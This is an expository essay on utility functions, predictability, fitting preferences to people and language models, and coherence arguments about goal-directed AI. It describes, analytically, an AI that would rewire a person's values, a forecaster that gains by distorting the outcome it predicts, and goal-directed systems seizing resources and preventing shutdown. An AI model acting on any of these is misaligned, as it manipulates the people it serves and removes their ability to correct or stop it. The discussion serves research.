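Averaging also carries a risk if whoever is doing it can change Sam. Mindermann and Armstrong describe an AI system that is nearly sure what a person wants but gives a small probability to the idea that, if it rewired him, his new aims would be his true ones. Say that probability is 1%, and leaving Sam alone is worth 10 on either view. Rewiring him to count floor tiles is worth only 5 by his present wants, but 1,000 by his new ones, because tiles are so easy to count. The average for rewiring him is

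0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95,

so the system would rewire him.

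## Could such a predictor exist, and what if the person reads the prediction?

Omega usually hides its predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the box that may hold the million is opaque, so the person can't see what Omega predicted. If that box were glass, someone determined to prove Omega wrong could take both boxes if they saw the million and only the glass box if they saw it was empty. Omega would then be wrong whether or not it put the million in, though it might still predict the same person correctly if the box were opaque.

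A machine can also do the opposite of what a prediction says it will do. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who knows this can predict how the box will respond to each message, as long as the box doesn't receive their prediction too.

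### People who work out the prediction

Keeping the prediction secret may not stop the person from falsifying it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person who wants above all to falsify a prediction and can work out what it is without hearing it, because she knows everything the predictor is relying on and has the time and skill to draw the same conclusions. If this information implies that she will walk, she works this out and takes the bus. If it implies that she will take the bus, she walks. In both cases the information implies something false, which true information can't do. True information therefore can't imply either choice, and Scriven concluded that the predictor can't make a justified, correct prediction even in private.

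One objection is that if the predictor knew everything about her, she would have to do what it predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what it would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, so at least once Scriven has almost certainly defied what an all-knowing predictor would have announced.

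This shows that people can defy predictions they have been told, but not that they can always work out a prediction nobody has announced. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the contrarian's reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through the predictor's.

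Suppose that to simulate the other, the predictor and the person each need at least one more step of calculation than the other has. If the predictor has a billion steps and she has a million, it can follow her whole attempt to simulate it and correctly predict that she will run out of steps and take the bus. If she has the billion, the predictor runs out first and has to guess. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

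So for any contrarian there may be a predictor with enough time to predict her, and for any predictor a contrarian with enough time to escape it. It doesn't follow that some contrarian can escape every predictor, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number. Scriven could give his contrarian unlimited time by letting her put off the choice until she has finished calculating. But then a predictor with unlimited time would also calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

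Omega therefore needs a large enough head start, and how large depends on the person. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone who, standing in front of the boxes, remembers a camp counsellor who once told him off for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp. Aaronson argues that because people could base the choice on anything in their heads, a reliable predictor must contain a complete copy of the person, and that the person then can't tell whether he is the copy.

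A commenter objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. That seems right for many people. Someone who has taken one box all his life on principle is easy to predict, whatever else has happened to him. Aaronson also mentions a possible obstacle in physics, the *no-cloning theorem*, which rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. This matters only if a person's choices depend on quantum details of the brain.

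### The paradox of predictability

Extra time doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its prediction. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a superintelligent computer that must predict which of two bulbs will light at noon and record its answer by pressing a red or blue button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button the computer pressed and lights the bulb it didn't predict.

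This seems to conflict with *determinism*, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the forces acting in nature and the position of every particle, and could calculate the whole future. Such an intelligence should be able to predict what the bulb will do, but the circuit makes any prediction it announces wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

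Ismael answers that determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. The future follows only from the complete state of the world, and nothing inside the world can collect all that information in time. For example, light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth. If a solar flare began five minutes ago, Omega can't know about it yet, but in three minutes the flare might cut off the radio on which the commuter hears the weather forecast.

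That is a real limit on Omega, but it doesn't seem to explain why the computer in front of the bulbs fails, since that computer could know all it needs about a small circuit on the same table. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst similarly objects to explanations that rely on imprecise measurement, because a predictor with slightly imprecise measurements could still foresee what a nearby device will do. Dorst prefers a view that Ismael held earlier, on which laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens. The laws then depend partly on the future, so a predictor with a contrary device ahead of it may not be in a position to know them.

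Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that resolving the paradox requires no special account of physics or laws. They compare it to a case where someone claims to predict correctly that you will eat eggs tomorrow morning, but adds that hearing this will make you decide against eggs. The claim contradicts itself, no matter who makes it or how much they know.

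Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but would still like to know why. Another part of Ismael's paper gives a reason that seems sufficient: the prediction is one of the causes of the event. Omega can still know which bulb will light, because it can decide to press the red button and privately expect blue. But it can't press the button for the colour it expects. As Dorst points out, a predictor outside the world wouldn't have this problem, because its prediction would never reach the circuit.

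### A table that Omega can't show

Omega can also write a utility function for a commuter who always defies the predictions she reads about her next journey. For each message that predicts a journey, the function assigns 1 to the other journey and 0 to the predicted one. It fits her choices perfectly as long as Omega doesn't show it to her.

The difficulty comes when Omega wants to show her the function itself. A complete table has to cover her reaction to every message, including every table she might read. Faced with a table, she looks up what it predicts she will do after reading that very table, and does the opposite. Here are three tables that Omega might show her:

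| She reads | It predicts that after A she will | It predicts that after B she will | It predicts that after C she will | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | **Walk** | Take the bus | Walk | Takes the bus |
| Table B | Take the bus | **Take the bus** | Walk | Walks |
| Table C | Walk | Walk | **Walk** | Takes the bus |

We can now show that she can never read the true table:

1. The true table has to say what she really does, which is to take the bus after A, walk after B and take the bus after C.
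2. It isn't table A, which is wrong about what she does after reading A. In the same way, B is wrong about B, and C is wrong about C.
3. Suppose Omega adds the true table to the collection as table D. It now needs an entry for what she does after reading D.
4. If the entry is "walk", she takes the bus. If it is "take the bus", she walks. The entry is false either way, so D isn't the true table.

The argument works for any number of tables, even an endless list, because the true table differs from each one in at least one place. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*, after the diagonal line of entries in bold. Dorst compares the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no machine can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a machine existed, we could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will stop, and then does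 the opposite.

The argument doesn't affect the proof that a function exists, because a function can fit what she does without anyone reading it. Omega could also show her a version of the table that leaves blank only the entry for what she does after reading it. Omega would still know what she would do, but she would have no prediction of that choice to defy. Or Omega could give the full table to her neighbour, as long as he keeps it secret.

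Scriven notes that the number of predictors a contrarian can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options she has. If she can only walk or take the bus, and Omega tells her she will walk while the neighbour tells her she will take the bus, one of them will be right.

### Forecasts that survive publication

Most people wouldn't take a worse journey just to make a point. In Scriven's definition, someone is a contrarian only if surprising the predictor is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. On a morning when rain is impossible, walking is worth 10 to the commuter and the bus is worth 6, so proving Omega wrong has to be worth more than 4:

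| Value of proving Omega wrong | Told "you will walk" | Told "you will take the bus" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walks, 10 against 6 | Walks, 10 against 6 | "Walk" |
| 3 | Walks, 10 against 9 | Walks, 13 against 6 | "Walk" |
| 5 | Takes the bus, 11 against 10 | Walks, 15 against 6 | Neither |
| −5 | Walks, 10 against 1 | Takes the bus, 6 against 5 | Both |

In the last row she hates proving Omega wrong, so she does whatever it predicts. An ordinary utility function with one extra term describes her in every row, including the one where no announcement comes true.

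A prediction that still comes true after it is announced is called a *fixed point*. Numerical forecasts often have a fixed point. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon used a fixed-point theorem to argue that social scientists can in principle publish correct predictions even though people react to them.

Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if there were no forecast. Some of them like to help the underdog, so for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the candidate loses a quarter of a point. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets only 57.5%. To find a forecast *x* that comes true, we solve

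*x* = 60 − 0.25(*x* − 50),

which gives *x* = 58. A forecast of 58% costs the candidate 2 points, and the result is 58%.

If the result changes smoothly with the forecast, some forecast always matches the result it produces. A forecast of 0% can't be higher than the result, and a forecast of 100% can't be lower. As we raise the forecast from 0% to 100%, it must equal the result at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of three or more parties.

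Scriven pointed out that a small change in a forecast may cause a large change in votes. Suppose a candidate would get 55% without a forecast, but supporters making up 10% of the electorate will abandon him if a forecast puts him above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 45%, and any other forecast produces 55%, so no forecast comes true. If only 3% would abandon him, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

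Even one voter who reads a forecast and wants to prove it wrong can prevent it from giving the exact count. Suppose 58 out of 99 voters will support a candidate whatever the forecast, and the hundredth wants to prove it wrong. If the forecast is 59 votes, she votes against him and he gets 58. If it is 58, she votes for him and he gets 59. Either forecast is within one vote, which is good enough for most purposes, but if she were the only voter, an error of one vote would make the forecast completely wrong.

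Omega might instead give the commuter a probability. Scriven thought a contrarian could defy this too, for instance by walking 70% of the time after hearing that the chance of walking is 30%. But someone who follows that rule can't defy a forecast of 50%, because she would then walk 50% of the time. To defy every forecast, she needs a sudden switch, such as always taking the bus if the forecast chance of walking is at least 50% and always walking if it is lower.

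Economies can have a similar problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster may also have a reason to avoid it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies forecasters that are scored for accuracy and whose forecasts influence events. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* of a bank failure makes the real probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*, because worried customers withdraw their money. The fixed point is 60%. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, announcing 60% brings an average penalty of 0.24. Announcing 100% is inaccurate, since the real probability is then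 80%, but it brings an average penalty of only 0.20 because it makes the outcome more certain.

### Two games in Newcomb's problem

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which of two games the person is playing. In one game, the person decides how likely each choice is, and the predictor decides how closely its prediction matches the choice. If the match is good, taking one box is best. In the other game, the predictor decides how likely each prediction is, and the person chooses independently of the prediction. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000.

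A person can't play both games at once. Suppose the person takes both boxes three quarters of the time, independently of the prediction, and the being predicts "both boxes" with probability *k*. The being is right with probability *k* when the person takes both boxes, and with probability 1 − *k* when the person takes one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the being can't be right 90% of the time about each choice, or even 51%. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the perfect accuracy in some versions of the problem is a distraction, because the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

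This shows that a person can't both choose freely in the second sense and face a good predictor. But a causal decision theorist doesn't have to claim that kind of freedom. She can accept that her choice and the prediction tend to match because both depend on what she is like, and still take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford deliberately leave causes out of their analysis, so they don't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

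They also cite an earlier proof that every prediction algorithm fails on at least one task. The task may differ for each algorithm, so the proof doesn't identify a person whom no algorithm could predict. It rules out an Omega that can answer every question about the world, but not one that is always right about a particular commuter's journeys.

### Using the function as a guide

The predictor and the contrarian can be the same person. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, mentions someone who is very good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Most of us aren't so contrary, but it is still odd to use a prediction of your own choice to make that choice.

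Suppose the commuter decides to live by the rule "1 for whatever I do". Whichever she chooses, walking or the bus, will get 1, so the rule can't help her choose. Omega's table gives 1 to the bus and 0 to walking, but only because she is going to take the bus, so she would have to decide before she could fill in the table herself.

Ismael compares making a decision to answering a question that nobody can get wrong. If we ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. The evidence doesn't favour any answer, so the machine can display the one whose effects it prefers. "What will I decide?" is similar, and the commuter needs preferences to answer it. Her utilities for a dry walk, the bus and a wet walk can help her, because she has them before she decides.

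Omega could show her the row that assigns 1 to taking the bus, and she might follow it. But if she follows whatever she reads, a row that assigned 1 to walking would also have come true. We would then learn from the table what Omega wanted her to do.

Utilities can't guide a person whose desires are about maximising utility itself. Someone who wants only *not* to maximise expected utility can never get what she wants, because all her options tie. Schwarz, in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, shows that adding an ordinary desire makes things worse. Suppose she must choose between an apple and a banana. Having the apple is worth 1 to her, and choosing an option that doesn't maximise expected utility is worth 2:

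| If the best option is | The apple is worth | The banana is worth | So the best option is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple | 1 | 2 | The banana |
| The banana | 3 | 0 | The apple |
| A tie | 1 | 0 | The apple |

Every assumption about which option is best is false, so Schwarz concludes that at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. With these numbers, the contradiction disappears if the apple is worth more than 2, since the apple can then be best even without the bonus for not maximising. Similarly, the commuter defies Omega only if doing so is worth more than the better journey. Schwarz suspects that weaker assumptions could also cause problems.

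This person will still pick one of the two pieces of fruit, and a trivial utility function will fit her choice. If Omega shows her that function first, she can take the other fruit and fail to maximise it, but then a different trivial function fits her choice.

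## How well do real choices fit a utility function, and how well can they be predicted?

Researchers usually observe only a few dozen of a person's choices, not their whole policy. They also restrict what utility may depend on, since otherwise some utility function would fit any record of choices. Under these restrictions, most people's choices don't fit any utility function exactly, but many come close, so economists need a way to measure how close.

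### Afriat's efficiency index

The shopper who contradicted herself bought 1 apple and 2 pears on one day and 2 apples and 1 pear on another. Each time she spent 5 when the other bundle cost 4.

Sidney Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index* measures such failures by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. Dziewulski and colleagues describe it as arguably the most common measure. If we compare each purchase only with bundles that cost up to 90% of what she spent, the limit is 4.50, and the bundle she passes over each day still costs less than that. At 80% the limit is 4, exactly what the other bundle costs, so each purchase shows only that what she bought is at least as good. She could then be indifferent between the two bundles, which removes the contradiction, so her index is 0.8. Someone who never violates GARP, the revealed preference axiom,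 scores 1.

An index of 0.8 means that some utility function rates each purchase at least as high as anything costing up to 80% of what she spent. For *a* apples and *p* pears, one such function is

U(*a*, *p*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*p* and 2*a* + *p*.

Each day she spends 5 on a bundle that scores 4, when she could have bought one with the same score for 4. If these scores reflect what she wants, she wastes a fifth of her money.

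The index also depends on the prices she faces. Suppose she buys the same two bundles, but the cheaper fruit costs 4 and the more expensive one costs 5. Each day she then spends 14 when she could have bought the other bundle for 13, so her index is 13/14, or about 0.93. She has changed her mind as completely as before, but at these prices it costs her less.

Researchers often deal with this by comparing people's scores with those of imaginary people who choose at random from the same budgets. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) warns that this comparison can mislead, because random choosers may score the same on two sets of budgets while a person with unstable preferences scores differently on them.

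### Dutch savers and Chinese shoppers

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. Each budget was a line on a graph showing the ways to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked an account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received a quarter of a euro per point for one round. The utility function could depend only on the number of points in each account, and more points had to be better.

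The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. In the published appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 23% of people had no violations and 45% scored above 0.95. They also simulated 25,000 people who picked random points on the budget lines. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices. Someone who puts every point in the blue account scores 1, even if red points are half the price and equally likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the colours swapped, which amounts to requiring that utility not depend on colour. The average score fell to 0.733.

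In their 2013 working paper, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower on consistency than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than people with high incomes. Households also had 15–19% more wealth if the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and family structure. The researchers take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.

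If so, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, checked this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In the experiment, the customers divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, and utility could depend only on the money in each account. For the shopping, the researchers used two years of receipts, and utility could depend only on how many kilos of meat and of vegetables a customer bought each month.

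The average index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. In a second experiment, with 302 other customers, scores on similar tasks were moderately correlated. People who were consistent when dividing money between two risky accounts also tended to be consistent when dividing it between themselves and a stranger.

Although the averages are similar, the two groups differ on another test. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices among that person's budgets 10,000 times and checked whether the real order scored higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. It did for 77% of people in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. The other shoppers aren't necessarily choosing at random. Someone who spends about 60% of her food money on meat every month has very stable habits, but she may well fail the test because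 shuffling her months changes almost nothing.

Choi and colleagues also point out that utility may depend on something the researchers don't measure. The choices still fit a utility function as long as that factor stays fixed, but if it changes, a person can seem to contradict herself. For example, a shopper who buys extra meat when her parents visit may have stable preferences, but a function based only on kilos of meat and vegetables doesn't account for the visits.

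### Stricter functions, worse fits

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed a 2014 experiment to measure how much worse a utility function fits people's choices as the requirements get stricter. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided money among three assets, only one of which would pay. They knew that the second asset had a one in three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance was split between the other two. This resembles Ellsberg's urn, which holds one red ball and two balls of unknown colour.

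In every version of the analysis, utility could depend only on what each asset would pay:

| What the utility function has to do | People who fit exactly | People with an index above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Give more money a higher number | 20 | At least 75% |
| Also treat the two uncertain assets alike and favour better known odds | 1 | 68.2% |
| Also treat all three assets alike | 0 | 44.8% |
| Be an expected utility, with each asset equally likely to pay | 0 | 28.6% |

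One participant bought nearly equal amounts of the two uncertain assets on almost every budget, which is a sensible way to avoid depending on unknown odds. The participant's index was 0.943 when any increasing utility function was allowed, but only 0.660 for expected utility. A low score in the last row can therefore come from a clear policy that doesn't fit expected utility.

Dembo and colleagues also compared these people with participants in a matching experiment who knew all three probabilities. The scores for the first and last rows were about the same in both experiments, so not knowing the odds didn't make people less consistent overall.

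### A race between options

Afriat's index measures how far people's choices depart from a ranking but doesn't explain why. Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, offers an explanation based on how people's attention shifts as they deliberate. According to *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, each moment of attention to a possible payoff adds weight to one option, and the person chooses an option once it is far enough ahead of the others.

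Suppose that each moment of attention moves the commuter one step towards walking with probability 0.6 and one step towards the bus with probability 0.4. The result depends on how big a lead she needs before she decides, and on whether habit gives the bus a head start:

| Lead needed | Chance she walks | Average number of moments | Chance she walks if the bus starts one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
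| 1 step | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 steps | 77% | 8 | 61% |
| 5 steps | 88% | 19 | 82% |

If she is in a hurry, she decides as soon as one option has a small lead, so she is less consistent and habit matters more. If the choice is important, she takes longer and usually chooses the option her payoffs favour. The theory also predicts how long a decision takes, which an ordinary utility function doesn't, so decision times can show that the theory is wrong.

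In 2001 Robert Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend extended decision field theory to three or more options, to explain effects such as people choosing an option more often when a slightly worse copy of it is added. Other psychologists have since built rival models in which support for each option also builds up towards a threshold, but by different rules. Evidence that people accumulate reasons before choosing therefore supports the whole family of models rather than decision field theory in particular.

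It also differs less from utility theory than it first appears to, because it still gives each payoff a fixed utility. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* counts this as a weakness, since people also change their minds about how much they value an outcome. One commenter doubted that success in artificial laboratory tasks justified such a complicated model.

### Predicting a particular person

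A predictor doesn't have to use a theory of choice. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than existing psychological models did. It has no fitted utility function, and its predictions may depend on anything in the written record of the experiment, including the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

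Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that doesn't think could produce the same outputs as one that does, so matching people's answers doesn't show that Centaur works as people do.

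These objections don't affect Centaur's value as a predictor, because the researchers tested it on people outside its training data. But the critics are right that accurate predictions alone don't explain why people choose as they do.

Researchers have also built "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on what that person has said before. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins gave the same answers as the people they modeled to about 69% of questions from a long-running social survey. The people themselves repeated only about 81% of their answers two weeks later, so the twins matched them about 85% as often as they matched themselves.

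This is a useful comparison, but people's own consistency isn't an upper limit. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, at random. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82,

but a predictor that always says "yes" is right 90% of the time. If her answer depends on her mood and the predictor knows her mood, it can do better still. A twin that scored 100% on Park's measure would only have matched people's own consistency, and would still be far from Omega.

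A twin can also match a person's answers at a high rate with little information about that person. If nine people in ten agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will be right 90% of the time. A stricter test is whether the twins differ from each other in the same ways as the people do. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared twins with their originals in 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2.

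### Utility functions for language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT and human participants each made 25 choices from budgets. Both scored high on consistency, far above random choosers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The fitted utility could depend only on the outcome described.

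A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

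More capable language models fit a utility function better. In the largest ones, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the prizes than those of smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The language models in this study date from 2024 and earlier, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence with a wider range of models and new outcomes. It also cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that examined models' actions rather than their stated preferences and found only moderate coherence.

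### Order, wording and context

Some of the answers depended on which option came first. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever was labelled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" indicates indifference when the model has to choose. They therefore averaged the answers over both orders, and the fitted utilities then predicted new choices better.

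Their reading of the $3,000 case is plausible, but averaging also removes a pattern that a predictor could use. The fitted function gives the car a 50% chance in either order, even though someone who knew which option was labelled A could predict GPT-4o's answer every time.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions in the middle of long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed.

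Other changes have a much larger effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a group vote in which individual and collective interests conflict. The models chose "Option B" in 4.3% of answers when the wording emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation. A utility function can fit that shift only if utility depends on how the choice is described as well as on its consequences.

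The two findings are compatible, because a translation or a typing error doesn't change a question's emphasis. The context in which people use a model may also matter. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o which implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently in different contexts, so a ranking measured in one may not hold in another.

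### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubt that one noisy ranking is enough, even when the wording and order stay the same. They had seven models compare jokes, possible victims of a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items of each kind. Utility could depend only on the item.

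Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking, with the same amount of random noise for each item. If it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain. They broke it even when comparing city populations, which have a correct ranking, so the inconsistency isn't limited to questions of value.

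This test doesn't quite apply to the functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because those allow some outcomes to have more noise than others. For example, let A, B and C have average utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0, and let the noise variance σ² be 8.5 for A and 0.5 for the others. A then beats B 57% of the time, and B beats C 84% of the time. But A beats C only 69% of the time, so the rule fails even though there is only one ranking.

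But unequal noise can't produce a full circle, because in Mazeika's formula the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a circle when the model GPT-OSS 20B chose whom the car should hit. The model chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

They suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses one of these rankings at random each time, with equal probability:

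- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The person therefore makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, so their usual choices form a circle even though each choice follows a ranking. In effect, utility now depends on both the item and the active ranking.

Mixtures of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one in Gemma 4 31B. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it found only one ranking even though the earlier test had also found too many violations in those eight, so mixed rankings can't be the whole explanation.

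### Prices and incentives

A ranking of options can also be consistent when the amounts stated for them are not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of what a person wanted and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. The utility of an offer was the item's value, which could be any amount, minus its price.

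Suppose two rooms each cost $120, and a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for the first and $150 for the second. The second room should then need to be $50 cheaper to be as good a deal as the first. If the model's estimate of that discount is $20, no set of values fits all three answers, even though the first room ranks higher both times. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, which persisted when they averaged over repeated answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results don't show whether models have consistent preferences of their own. But software that uses such estimates may recommend a different room depending on how the question is put to the model.

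Even a function that predicts choices very well may not predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. As in Mazeika's study, utility could depend only on the outcome. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

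Zhou and Ackerman then gave the same models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have written better for outcomes they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been offered preferred the work written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

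The models were able to do better work. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund also affected the models' work. When it was plainly harmful, judges preferred that work to work written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

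## Does maximising some utility function mean pursuing goals?

A utility function predicted most of the choices made by the language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested, but the models wrote no better when the outcome at stake was one they ranked highly. So a utility function can fit a system that doesn't work to bring anything about. This matters because most of the dangers people fear from advanced AI come from *goal-directed* systems, which act to bring about some result. Such a system has reason to gather money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off, because these things help with almost any goal.

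### The fruit trader

A *coherence argument* is meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will accept avoidable losses. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but three cents less, and it is willing to repeat the cycle.

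Yudkowsky inferred that a very capable agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser. If we could see it losing money through inconsistent choices, an agent much more intelligent than us could see this too, and would stop. Some inconsistencies might remain because fixing them would take more resources than they waste, but we wouldn't be able to exploit them. Many readers went further and concluded that a very capable AI must pursue goals.

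### The twitching robot

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this last step fails, because the trivial utility function fits any definite policy. His example is a robot that just twitches, with its motors wired to a random number generator. If we count the numbers as part of the robot's history, its policy is definite and the trivial function fits it strictly. But the robot isn't trying to achieve anything, so something can maximise a utility function without having goals.

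One commenter suggested that the robot could still be dangerous, since it might seize resources to make sure it never stopped twitching. Shah replied that a robot built to twitch as much as possible would be a different machine. If the random robot is going to break down on Thursday, it does nothing to prevent this, and the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns a utility of 1 to breaking down then.

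The fruit trader can use the same excuse. If outcomes are complete histories, perhaps it valued that exact round of trades at more than three cents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that people often pay to end up where they started. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back hasn't been tricked, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

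Shah also asked how the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could show that AI is dangerous. In a world without chance, where an AI could predict everything, the theorem would require little more than transitive preferences. If an AI in that world could still be dangerous, the danger must come from what it ranks highly, which the theorem does not restrict.

AI systems may still have goals. Shah expects people to build goal-directed systems, and now thinks existing training methods are fairly likely to produce them. These are predictions about people and training, so they need separate evidence.

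The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts Shah's point but doubts that Yudkowsky was making the mistake. She reads Yudkowsky as saying that *if* an agent has goals, it should maximise expected utility in pursuing them. Shah agrees that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think.

### What the agent itself prefers

Grace thinks Shah's objection proves less than people assume. Even if a utility maximiser could behave in any way at all, it may be much more likely to behave in some ways than in others. And to be coherent, an agent has to be coherent by its own preferences, not just by preferences an observer could invent to justify what it did.

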